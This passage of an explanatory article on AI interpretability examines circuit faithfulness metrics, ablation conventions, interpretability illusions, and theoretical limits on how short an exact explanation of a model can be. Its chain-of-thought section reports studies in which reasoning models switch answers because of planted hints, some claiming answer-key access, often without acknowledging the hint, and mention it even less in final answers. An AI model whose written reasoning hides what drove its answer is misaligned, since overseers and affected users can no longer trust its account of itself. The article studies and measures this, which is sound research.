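Completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

If the full model scores 3.5, the circuit alone 2.9, the rest of the model without the circuit 1.1, and the empty network 0.5, then faithfulness is 2.4 / 3 = 0.8 and completeness is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. Ideally, faithfulness would be 1 and completeness 0. This version of completeness is much less demanding than the one from 2022, because it involves switching off the whole circuit once, without searching for a group of parts that would make the circuit fail the test.

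A circuit can be faithful well before it is complete. *Sparse Transformer* tested circuits for 16 prompts and found that a median of 12 neurons was enough to reach a faithfulness of 0.95. With 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits reached that score, but switching the circuit off cut the probability of the expected word at least fivefold for only 11. For some prompts, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, yet much of the word's probability remained without it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls the extreme case strong circuit non-uniqueness, where two circuits with little overlap are both faithful within the same tolerance, so a faithfulness score can't show which of them the model uses.

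Researchers still struggle to show that a circuit has no superfluous parts. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gave language models extra training to concentrate each task in fewer connections. On the name task, cutting the circuit's connections reduced median accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98, so the circuits mattered. But only 15% of their connections mattered individually. In five of the seven cases where every subset could be checked, a smaller subset was also faithful.

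### What "off" means

A researcher who removes part of a network's calculation has to supply a number in its place, because the next step needs one. The choice of number can decide the result.

Suppose one unit in the bank's network outputs 2 for every applicant, and the network approves an applicant when all the units' outputs add up to more than 3. If the other units add up to 2, setting this unit to zero would turn an approval into a refusal. Setting it to its average, which is also 2, would change nothing. So the unit belongs to the circuit if "off" means zero, but not if it means the average.

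Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that whether a connection appears to matter can depend on what replaces its activity during the test. They studied a tiny network built to report what share of the letters so far are x's. One connection carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input, so it is essential when its activity is replaced with zeros but irrelevant when the replacement is taken from another input. An earlier study had tested three search methods that used activity from another input, but graded them against the circuit defined by using zeros, so the methods appeared to fall short. When they were graded against the circuit defined by their own type of replacement, and two of them were adapted to rank connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

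Miller and colleagues also retested the GPT-2 name circuit. The original 87% came from replacing each head's activity with an average over similar sentences with other names. When they switched off connections between heads instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores fell when they used activity from one other sentence instead of an average. The result also depended on whether they averaged the scores before or after turning them into percentages. A few individual sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The score is a ratio, so it can get this large when the full model barely prefers either name.

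They conclude that the meaning of "off" is part of the task. Zeros also destroy whatever makes the model produce a name at all, so a circuit has to include that machinery to pass. Averages preserve it, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. This view is sensible, but it makes a faithfulness score close to meaningless without a definition of "off", and some circuits fail when that definition changes. *Circuit Condensation* found its circuits using activity from altered prompts. When averages replaced that activity, circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in two models and 0.92 in a third.

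Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. It replaces the model's activity with activity from any other input that the explanation treats as equivalent, so a vague explanation fails quickly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than a test that replaces activity with averages, and uses averages instead.

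To compare methods at all, researchers need to agree on a convention. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set one for a public benchmark, in which "off" means activity from a fixed counterpart input, such as the same question with its options in a different order. Each method supplies circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1% of the model's connections. The benchmark calculates the faithfulness f at each size k and measures how far it strays from 1:

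Circuit-model distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

A perfect method gets 0, and one that recovers half the score at every size gets 0.5. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The last two columns come from the same search method, which estimates the effect of switching off each connection. They differ only in what counted as "off" during the search.

| Task | Random circuit | Search with averages | Search with counterpart inputs |
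|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Two-digit arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Questions about an object's colour | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Easy school science questions | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Harder school science questions | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

For GPT-2 on the name task, the choice moved the score from 0.29 to 0.03. Mueller and colleagues point out that some of this improvement arises because the benchmark also uses counterpart inputs for the final scoring. More worryingly, the circuits in the table fit the well-studied toy tasks almost perfectly but fit ordinary questions less well. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark in which one entry scored 0.01 on names and arithmetic with Llama but 0.45 on the colour questions.

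*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that the distance penalizes a method for correctly finding parts that work against the right answer, because including them lowers f. Mueller and colleagues offer a companion score that rewards only parts that help produce the right answer.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check methods against it. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. The best method reached 0.81. But a good distance on one model didn't guarantee the right circuit in another. Calculating the exact effect of each connection had achieved an excellent distance of 0.02 on GPT-2's name task, but it scored only 0.28 here, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. This method is slow, so they had to run it on fewer examples,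 which may explain part of the failure. It also tests each connection alone, so it can miss connections that compensate for each other.

### Can an intervention create a false explanation?

Switching off whole components is crude, because a network may store a piece of information as a pattern across many units. Such a pattern is called a direction. To test one, researchers run the network on one input but set its activity along that direction to the value it has on a different input. If h is the original activity, h′ the activity on the other input and v the direction, with length 1, the new activity is:

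h + (v·h′ − v·h) v

Makelov and colleagues showed that the output can change as it would for the other input even when the direction does not carry the relevant information.

Their example is a network with three units that hold x, 0 and x when the input is x. The output is 0 × the first unit + 2 × the second + 1 × the third, which equals x. The third unit supplies this value, the first cannot affect the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0.

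Suppose this network runs on x = 1 and we swap in some of its activity from x = 5. Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, which is correct for x = 5. Swapping along the direction that combines the first two units equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Comparing outputs therefore can't distinguish this direction from the third unit, though the network never normally uses the direction. The second swap gives the right output because it turns a difference in the dead first unit into activity in the idle second unit.

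Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2's name task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until swapping along it produces the desired output. They intended each swap to make the model rank the wrong name above the correct one. In the last row, the row-space part of a direction is the part that a given set of weights responds to.

| Activity swapped | Fall in the lead of the right name | Answers that flipped |
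|---|---|---|
| All of one block of neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| A direction within that block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The part of that direction that later layers can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the main stream between layers | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The row-space part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole block slightly helped the right name, but swapping a single direction inside it cut that name's lead by almost half. Removing the part of the direction that no later layer can read eliminated most of this effect, as the toy example suggests. The direction in the main stream kept nearly all its effect after a similar removal, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as genuine.

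In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend the search method, which members of their group had developed. They argue that the trimming check would also reject the toy network's third unit. The part of that unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping with this vector moves the output only from 1 to 1.8.

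But that vector is less than half as long as it should be, since a direction should have length 1. When it is rescaled to length 1, the swap gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third unit passes the check. Wu and colleagues expected this rescaling to make the discrepancy larger, but in this network it removes the discrepancy. The suspicious direction also passes, so the check can't distinguish it from the third unit here. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are somewhat artificial in the toy network, where rotating the three units can turn the suspicious direction into the genuine one. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

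Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the experiments. They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and note that a lead can halve without mattering, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's lead was much bigger than that. The right name was typically about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and cutting the lead by 46.7% would reduce this to about 6 times, which is a real change even if the answer stays the same. A second set of experiments, on recalling facts, has a worse problem. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may do nothing except produce that answer.

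The remaining disagreement is over what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues consider the idle pathways facts about the network's geometry that a good method should reveal. That view is reasonable if the goal is to steer the model. But a pathway that was idle when the model gave a wrong answer doesn't help an engineer find out what produced that answer.

Testing on fresh examples at least removes the overfitting. One hypothesis in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. Since 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't, moving the "carry" activity from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. With distributed alignment search, such predictions held in at most 65% of tests on Llama 3.1 and 35% on Google's Gemma 2. The same method did much better on easy science questions, where swapping the activity that represents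 the correct option's position worked in 84% and 88% of tests in the best layers, so carrying the one is at best a partial account of how these models add.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is the model's explanation of itself, but it may not mention what determined the answer.

Researchers test this by planting a cause. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered once without help and again with various hints towards a randomly chosen wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the answer switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged it:

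Acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Young calls this rate faithfulness, but it covers only one planted cause and leaves the rest of the reasoning untested. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the overall rate was 69.7% (7,161 of 10,276). It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted the rate.

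These figures depend heavily on how the cases are judged. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases in other ways. A search for telltale phrases gave 74.4%, and the same search backed by a panel of three language models gave 82.6%.

| Hint towards the wrong option | Cases | Claude as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose it before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
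| A professor favours it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data label it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

On the professor hints, the two methods agreed in 56.5% of cases, barely above the 54% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.06. Nearly all the disagreements were cases that only the phrase search and panel accepted, where the reasoning mentioned the professor but Claude did not find that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. The methods also ranked the models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one and seventh by the other. Young did not check either method against human labels, so it is unclear which is more accurate.

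A user may see only the final answer, which mentions the hint less often than the reasoning does. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran hint tests on three small models. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint influenced a model, the model's text did not mention it. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any short account of a large calculation must omit things, so a text that leaves out the hint may be incomplete and still describe part of what the model did.

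To test this, they took the texts that had failed and replaced each with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so those texts had contributed to the answer. Like other deletion tests, this one is weakened by giving the model a strange input to reason from. It also shows only that the texts affected the answer, which a misleading argument can do as much as an honest one.

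Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many reasoning texts for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts would mention the hint. If c of n samples mention it, this chance is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With a professor's hint, one model reached almost 0.9 at k = 16. With hints in hidden data or visual markers, extra samples made little difference. This suggests that models can put some hints into words but rarely do so with others. But a high value at k = 16 is easy to reach, because a hint that appears in only one text in ten has about an 81% chance of appearing at least once in 16 independent tries. A rejected borrower gets only one explanation, which at that rate would omit the hint nine times out of ten.

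## Why can no simpler explanation match a complex system exactly?

Testing can show that one simple explanation is wrong, but not that all of them are. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, and Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, try to prove the general claim. Rao compares an explanation with the complexity of the model, while Suzuki and Wang compare it with the complexity of the answers the model has to give. Each paper's main theorem is correct but rules out much less than the title suggests.

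### An explanation as a shorter program

Rao treats an AI system as a function f that assigns an output to every input. An explanation is another function, g, that approximates f and is simple enough for a person to understand. This framework therefore counts only surrogate models as explanations, and excludes highlighting the pixels in an image that influenced the output.

Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so an explanation g counts as interpretable if K(g), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, is at most some limit k. There are only 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of k bits or fewer, so at most that many functions can meet the limit.

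Simplifying an explanation introduces error, which Rao defines in two ways. The worst-case error is the largest disagreement between the model f and the explanation g on any input, while the average error gives more weight to common inputs. A model is hard to explain if even the best k-bit explanation has a large error or, equivalently, if a small error requires many bits.

The bank's loan model shows the trade-off if we replace K with the description length of a decision tree. A tree that refuses everyone takes 2 bits and is wrong on 43.75% of rows. The three-question tree takes 37 bits and is wrong on 6.25%, and the exact tree takes 100 bits.

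Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem states that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant c, then f and g must differ on at least one input. The proof is short:

1. Suppose g is simpler than f but agrees with it on every input.
2. Then g and f are the same function.
3. The shortest program for g therefore also computes f.
4. So K(f) can't be greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

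The proof never uses c, so any explanation g with K(g) < K(f) must differ from f on at least one input. A constant matters only if f and g are measured in different programming languages. Switching languages changes complexity by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two.

The theorem follows from the definition of complexity. If a shorter program matched the model on every input, K(f) would be that shorter length. The same reasoning applies to a train timetable or a tax table, so it isn't specific to AI. The theorem doesn't establish whether a real model's K(f) is larger than a person can cope with, which is what matters.

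Rao also derives a minimum for the worst-case error, equal to the smallest possible distance between a correct output and a wrong one. If the distance between "approve" and "refuse" is 1, a single wrong row produces the maximum error, so the three-question rule, which is wrong on 64 rows, has the same worst-case error as a rule that is wrong on all 1,024. For a model that can output any real number, a wrong output can be arbitrarily close to the correct one, so the minimum is zero. Rao's separate bounds for random and smooth functions are more informative about the size of the error.

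### Large networks with short explanations

A model with many parameters can still compute a simple function. Suppose a network with thousands of weights approves a loan whenever the number of "yes" answers on a ten-question form is odd. That one-line rule explains its decisions exactly. The rule is far shorter than the list of weights, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the function itself is simple. As a decision tree, the same function would take 7,163 bits, since every path would have to include all ten questions.

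Rao's formula for a network's complexity is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bits in each. It gives only an upper limit, and for the bank's network that limit is far too high.

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) reports that complexity rose and fell in networks whose number of parameters stayed the same. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to do arithmetic with remainders after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 leaves a remainder of 37. Each task had 12,769 possible equations, and the networks saw 20% or 30% of them in training.

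Researchers estimated a network's complexity by rounding its weights and simplifying its weight matrices as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressing the result with an ordinary file-compression program. The compressed file grew while the network memorised its training examples, and shrank much later, when the network found a pattern that also worked on equations it had not seen. For networks trained without any pressure towards simplicity, the files stayed large and the networks never found the pattern. Compressing the original weights revealed almost none of this, because those weights were full of random noise from training.

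If a network has perfectly learned to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, that rule explains its answers exactly. If a network of the same size had memorised random answers, no explanation would be much shorter than the list of answers. The number of weights alone isn't enough to tell the two networks apart.

File size can't settle the question either, because it is another upper limit. Better compression might shrink the file further, and the file in this experiment described a simplified copy of the network. Proving that a particular network has no short exact explanation would require a lower limit on K(f), and no general method provides useful ones. The Complexity Gap Theorem therefore can't show that a particular large model can't be explained simply.

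A short exact explanation can also be useless, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned from the rules of its games and a training method, with no human data. Because both are simple to describe, the resulting network contains almost no information by Kolmogorov's measure, even though it is large and plays at a superhuman level.

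In Rao's framework, a program that rebuilt this network by repeating its training would count as a simple explanation with no error. But like any training recipe, it would not show why the finished network ranks one move above another.

### Errors on inputs that never occur

Rao also claims that any explanation simpler than the model must have an average error above zero. This is false if the model's complicated behaviour is confined to inputs that never occur.

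Suppose the bank lends only to homeowners. The 64 rows on which the three-question rule is wrong all describe renters, so the rule is right about every applicant the bank sees. Its average error is zero, even though it computes a simpler function than the network does.

The saving can be arbitrarily large. Imagine that the form had 20 more boxes that no applicant ever ticked, and that the network had a fixed verdict, originally chosen by coin toss, for every form with at least one of those boxes ticked. The full table would then contain more than a billion coin-toss verdicts. Almost certainly no program much shorter than a billion bits could reproduce them, but the three-question rule would still make no mistakes about the bank's actual applicants.

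Rao's proof considers this situation but makes an error near the end. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose a simple explanation g matches the model f on every input that occurs.
2. Define a new function f′, which matches f on the inputs that occur and follows some simple rule on the rest.
3. A short program can compute f′ by using g for the inputs that occur and the simple rule for the others, so f′ is simpler than f.
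4. This supposedly contradicts the definition of K(f), because a program for f′ together with some corrections would be a shorter description of f.

The last step fails because f′ and f are different functions, and the corrections can take up all the space that f′ saved. In the example with the extra boxes, the corrections consist of a billion coin tosses. The third step also has a gap because it assumes that a few bits can specify which inputs occur. That is true of "homeowners" but not of an arbitrary list of people.

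Rao's claim does hold if every input has some chance of occurring. Only finitely many functions have programs of k bits or fewer, so one of them has the lowest average error. If k is below K(f), that function differs from the model on some input. Because that input sometimes occurs, the average error is above zero, though it can be very small if the input is rare.

The failed lemma also supports Rao's statement that a perfect explanation must be exactly as complex as the model. This is true if "perfect" means right on every possible input. An explanation that only has to be right on the inputs that occur can be as simple as the simplest function that agrees with the model on those inputs, which may be much simpler than the model.

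### Complex answers instead of complex models

Suzuki and Wang's theorem, from May 2026, covers models whose outputs involve chance, such as chatbots and image generators. According to the theorem, four conditions can't all be true at once: the environment is complex, the model performs well, the explanation of the model is short, and that explanation is "completely faithful".

Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of each of the model's possible answers as precisely as anyone wants. This definition requires perfect fidelity to those probabilities, but not faithfulness to how the model computes them. They require a calculation because otherwise a unique serial number for each model could count as an explanation.

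The standard also requires an explanation to match the model's probabilities, not just its most likely answer. "Add the numbers and give the remainder" may match every answer of a trained arithmetic network, but it would fail this test if the network gave the right answer a probability of 99.8% and spread the rest over wrong ones.

Performance is the model's average loss. If the model gives answer y to question x with probability Q(y | x), its loss when y is correct is −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The loss is 3 bits if the model gives the correct answer with a probability of one in eight, and zero if it is certain to give it.

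Suzuki and Wang use shortness as a proxy for interpretability because nobody can understand a text that is too long to read, although a short text can still be obscure. Someone reading 238 words a minute, day and night, would read about 4 billion bits in a year. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, takes up 28 billion bits even at 4 bits per parameter, and would take that person about seven years to read.

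The environment is complex if its correct answers are complex. Suzuki and Wang measure this complexity as the length of the shortest program that prints the answer y when given the question x, written C(y | x), averaged over the questions and answers that occur. The theorem would be false if it didn't require a complex environment. For example, if the correct answer always repeated the question, a perfect model would have a one-line explanation.

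They show that measuring the complexity of the environment's probabilities, rather than its answers, would not work. Suppose a simple environment is changed by moving a tiny amount of probability from a simple answer to an extremely complex one. Anyone with a program for the new probabilities could use it to find the answer that became more likely, so the program must be nearly as complex as that answer. But a model that ignores the change has a short explanation and performs almost as well as a perfect one. As with the bank's exception, the complexity lies in something that hardly ever happens. Averaging over actual answers avoids this problem.

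### Sending an answer in two parts

The theorem comes from a method of compressing an answer. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the question x, and the sender wants to transmit the answer y in as few bits as possible:

1. The sender transmits an exact explanation of how the model responds to x.
2. The receiver runs the fixed program on the explanation, which gives the probability of every possible answer.
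3. Both use these probabilities to assign each answer a codeword, with shorter codewords for more likely answers.
4. The sender transmits the codeword for y, and the receiver looks it up.

If the model gives four possible answers with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, suitable codewords are 0, 10, 110 and 111. Their lengths are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which equal −log₂ Q for each answer. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) describes the Shannon–Fano code, which comes within one bit of this length for other probabilities. Suzuki and Wang's version allows about four extra bits because it works with approximate probabilities.

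The explanation and the codeword, together with a fixed decoder, make up a program that prints y when given x. No such program can be shorter than C(y | x). If the explanation is E bits long, this gives:

−log₂ Q(y | x) + E + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ C(y | x) − c

The logarithm of E accounts for marking where the explanation ends and the codeword begins. The constant c accounts for the decoder and the program that interprets explanations. It is the same for every model, question and answer. Averaging both sides over the questions and answers that occur gives the full theorem.

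For example, suppose the complexity is 10,000 bits, the loss is 2,000 bits, and the explanation uses 7 bits per character. Ignoring c, the explanation and its end marker must account for the remaining 8,000 bits. The marker takes about 26 bits, so the explanation needs at least 1,140 characters.

The loss is the part of the answer that the model couldn't predict. An exact explanation must contain the knowledge that let the model predict the rest, unless the question contains that knowledge or a short program can work it out. A model that correctly recites a hundred arbitrary telephone numbers must store those numbers somewhere, and any exact explanation of the model must contain them too.

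### How long does the explanation have to be?

An explanation of 1,140 characters is about 250 words and takes about a minute to read. The answer it explains must be longer. A program can always print an answer by quoting it, which takes 7 bits per character plus a short instruction, so an answer with a complexity of 10,000 bits has at least about 1,430 characters. The theorem never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, so anyone who can read the answer can read an explanation of the required length.

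If a model always gives the same answer to a particular question, quoting that answer is an exact explanation, because the fixed program can calculate every probability from the statement "Asked x, the model replies y with certainty." This explanation is short for any answer of ordinary length, however complex, but it doesn't tell anyone why the model gave that answer.

Suzuki and Wang's theorem is about explanations that each cover one question. They add that an explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as any of these, apart from a constant. Even so, applying the theorem one answer at a time proves at most that the whole-model explanation must be about as long as the longest answer. Their figure of 28 billion bits shows that a file of weights makes a bad explanation, but the theorem doesn't show that a better one would have to be anywhere near that long.

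The theorem becomes stronger if the "question" is a list of questions and the "answer" is the list of replies. If 1,000 questions like the one in the example have answers with nothing in common, the answers' combined complexity is 10 million bits and the combined loss is 2 million bits. An explanation of the whole model then needs more than 1.1 million characters, or about 17 hours of reading. If the answers all draw on the same few facts, the required length could be far lower. Nobody knows where real answers fall between these two cases.

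Suzuki and Wang accept that the complexity of a realistic environment is practically impossible to calculate, so they hypothesize that no short program will ever produce good general text. They point out that computers generated text poorly until large language models arrived. The hypothesis is plausible, since good answers depend on many names, dates and other facts that nobody could derive from the question. But the claim that today's chatbots can't have short exact explanations depends on this hypothesis as much as on the theorem.

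They argue that the theorem also applies to long explanations that are easy to follow because they are regular. Any such explanation has a short equivalent, just as the string "01" repeated a million times can be replaced by an instruction to write "01" a million times. If the theorem rules out every short explanation, it also rules out long ones that reduce to a short one.

### Random answers and arbitrary facts

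Randomness can make an answer complex without making the explanation longer. Suppose someone asks a model for the results of 10,000 coin tosses. Almost every answer has a complexity close to 10,000 bits. A perfect model gives each sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so its loss is also 10,000 bits. The loss accounts for the answer's complexity, so the explanation can be as short as "it tosses a fair coin 10,000 times" and still be exact.

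Complexity and unpredictability often go together. Entropy is the average loss of a model that uses the true probabilities, and no model can have a lower average loss. Entropy is also closely related to the average complexity of outcomes, as Grünwald and Vitányi discuss. Where the two are equal, even a perfect model's loss accounts for all the complexity, so the theorem does not require there to be any explanation.

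*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) uses a similar comparison to test whether an outcome is random. The test subtracts a quantity close to the outcome's complexity from −log₂ of its probability. A large result means the outcome has a regularity the probabilities don't account for. Suzuki and Wang's theorem depends on the opposite case, in which an answer is more complex than expected from its probability under the model.

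Their Proposition 7 proves that this excess can be arbitrarily large. The environment in the proof has one question with one fixed answer, chosen to have a complexity of more than n bits. The answer never varies, so the entropy is zero, but a perfect model's explanation needs about n bits. Grünwald and Vitányi make a similar point about a source that can send only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, although each message can be arbitrarily complex.

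The proposition shows that the theorem applies in at least one case, but the environment in its example is extremely different from a chatbot's. There, quoting the single answer explains the model completely. The proposition gives no estimate of the excess in ordinary conversation, which would determine how long a chatbot's explanation has to be.

The excess also has an upper limit. The sender could transmit any answer by sending a program for the environment's true probabilities, followed by a codeword for the answer, so the average complexity can't exceed the entropy by much more than the length of that program. For a good model, then, the theorem never requires an explanation much longer than a complete description of how correct answers depend on questions. If the subject is simple apart from some noise, the required length is small.

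### Internal states, readers and running time

Suzuki and Wang remark that the same inequality applies if the numbers inside the network are attached to each visible answer and the explanation has to account for both. Such an explanation would be more faithful to the computation, but it might have to be much longer, because a large network produces far more internal numbers than words.

This extension changes what the theorem means, because no set of internal numbers is correct in the way an answer is, so "good performance" has no clear meaning for them. The inequality for single outputs still holds. For a network with no randomness, the loss on its own internal numbers is zero, and an exact explanation must be about as long as the shortest program that produces them from the question. A printout of the numbers would again be enough for one question, though it would explain very little.

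The constant c also depends on an assumption about the reader, because it includes three times the length of the program that interprets explanations. If that program is 10,000 bits long, c is at least 30,000 bits, and the requirement of 1,140 characters disappears. A tighter version of the proof includes the program's length only once, plus a small logarithmic term, but even this removes the requirement in the example.

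The interpreting program represents what the reader already knows. If it contained a complete copy of GPT-2, the phrase "this is GPT-2" would be an exact explanation of that model. People rely on shared knowledge in the same way when they call something "ordinary long division". The theorem therefore matters only when the answers contain much more information than the reader already has. The list of 1,000 unrelated questions would meet this condition for a reader represented by a 10,000-bit program, but perhaps not for an expert in the subject.

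Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they put no limit on running time, so an explanation that a person could work through might have to be far longer than the theorem requires. They suggest studying tasks that can't be done quickly, since transformers and image generators reuse the same parameters many times and so perform more computation than their size suggests.

The other limitation is that they don't measure degrees of fidelity. An explanation that gets one probability slightly wrong falls outside the theorem, just like one that is wrong about everything. Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should give up exact explanations and describe the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. But a bank can't use their inequality to work out whether an explanation that is right about 99% of applicants has to be nearly as long as an exact one or could be a tenth of the length.

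## How much accuracy is lost for each gain in simplicity?

An explanation can be shorter if it is allowed to contain errors, and how much shorter depends on how much pattern there is in the model's decisions. The worst case is a model whose decisions have no pattern.

### A table filled by coin flips

Suppose the bank fills in the 1,024 rows of its loan table by tossing a coin. An exact description will almost certainly take about 1,024 bits, because no row helps to predict another. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory founded by Claude Shannon, gives the shortest possible description when some rows may be wrong. If e is the share of wrong rows, the description needs this many bits per row:

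1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

| Errors allowed | Wrong rows | Bits needed for all 1,024 rows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,024 |
| 1% | 10 | 941 |
| 10% | 102 | 544 |
| 25% | 256 | 193 |
| 50% | 512 | 0 |

The limit comes from counting. A description that may be wrong about up to 102 rows can stand for roughly 2⁴⁸⁰ different tables. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables, so covering them all takes at least 2⁵⁴⁴ descriptions, and specifying one of them takes 544 bits.

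Obvious methods don't get close to this limit. Storing half the rows and guessing the rest takes 512 bits and gets about 25% of rows wrong. Dividing the rows into groups of three and storing only each group's majority verdict has the same error rate on average, but takes only 342 bits. More elaborate codes can approach the 193-bit limit.

For a model without patterns, the last few percent of accuracy take the most bits to explain. Allowing ten wrong rows saves 83 bits, or about eight bits per row, while raising the error rate from 49% to 50% saves less than one bit in total.

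Trained models are rarely this bad, because training fits them to patterns in the data. The three-question tree uses 37 bits to reach its accuracy on the bank's real network, while a coin-flip table would need about 679 bits for the same accuracy.

### An overstated limit for random functions

Rao also has a theorem about coin-flip tables, but it claims far more than rate-distortion theory allows. According to the theorem, for almost every random table with n yes-or-no questions, every explanation of up to 2ⁿ − n bits, minus a constant, is wrong on at least 25% of rows. For ten questions, the theorem would require any more accurate explanation to be almost as long as the table itself.

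A simple counterexample is to store 600 of the 1,024 rows and give the other 424 whichever verdict is more common among them. At most 212 rows, or about 21% of the table, will be wrong. The explanation takes 601 bits plus a short program for reading it. The same method works on a table of any size, since storing 60% of the rows keeps the error at or below 20%.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Rao correctly shows that any one explanation has at most about a 2⁻¹⁸⁵ chance of matching three quarters of a random 1,024-row table. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ explanations of k bits or fewer, so the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ × 2⁻¹⁸⁵. This limit, called a union bound, works well for short explanations, but for k = 1,000 it is about 2⁸¹⁶, which is useless because no probability can be greater than 1.

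The argument proves the theorem for explanations of up to 173 bits, about 17% of the table's length. Rate-distortion theory puts the true limit at about 193 bits, so this result is close to the best possible. A random table is hard to explain, but an explanation half as long as the table can get far more than three quarters of the entries right.

### Smooth functions and the number of inputs

Many models output a number instead of a decision, and similar inputs usually get similar numbers. Suppose the bank's model calculates a risk score from inputs such as income and age, each rescaled from 0 to 1. The model is L-Lipschitz if the scores of any two applicants a distance r apart differ by at most L × r.

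Rao explains such a model with a grid. Divide each of the d inputs into m equal intervals, which creates mᵈ cells, and record the model's score at the centre of each cell. No applicant is further than √d / 2m from the centre of their cell, so the recorded score is wrong by at most L√d / 2m. With L = 1, the grid needs this many cells:

| Largest error allowed | Cells for 2 inputs | Cells for 10 inputs |
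|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64 | 1.1 trillion |
| 0.05 | 225 | 1.1 quadrillion |

Halving the error multiplies the number of cells by about four for two inputs and by 1,024 for ten. A grid of this size is enough, but a shorter explanation often exists.

Rao tries to rule out shorter explanations by arguing that every explanation of k bits has a worst-case error of at least roughly L / 2^(k/d). This bound can't hold for all smooth functions. A model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 is perfectly smooth, and "the score is always 0.5" explains it without error. The proof treats L, the most that a function may vary, as the amount that every function does vary. It also assumes that an explanation gives the same score throughout each region, but a short formula such as "the score equals the income" can give each person a different score.

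Even where the bound holds, it is too weak to support Rao's conclusion that the exponential growth is unavoidable. For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, it requires only about 33 bits.

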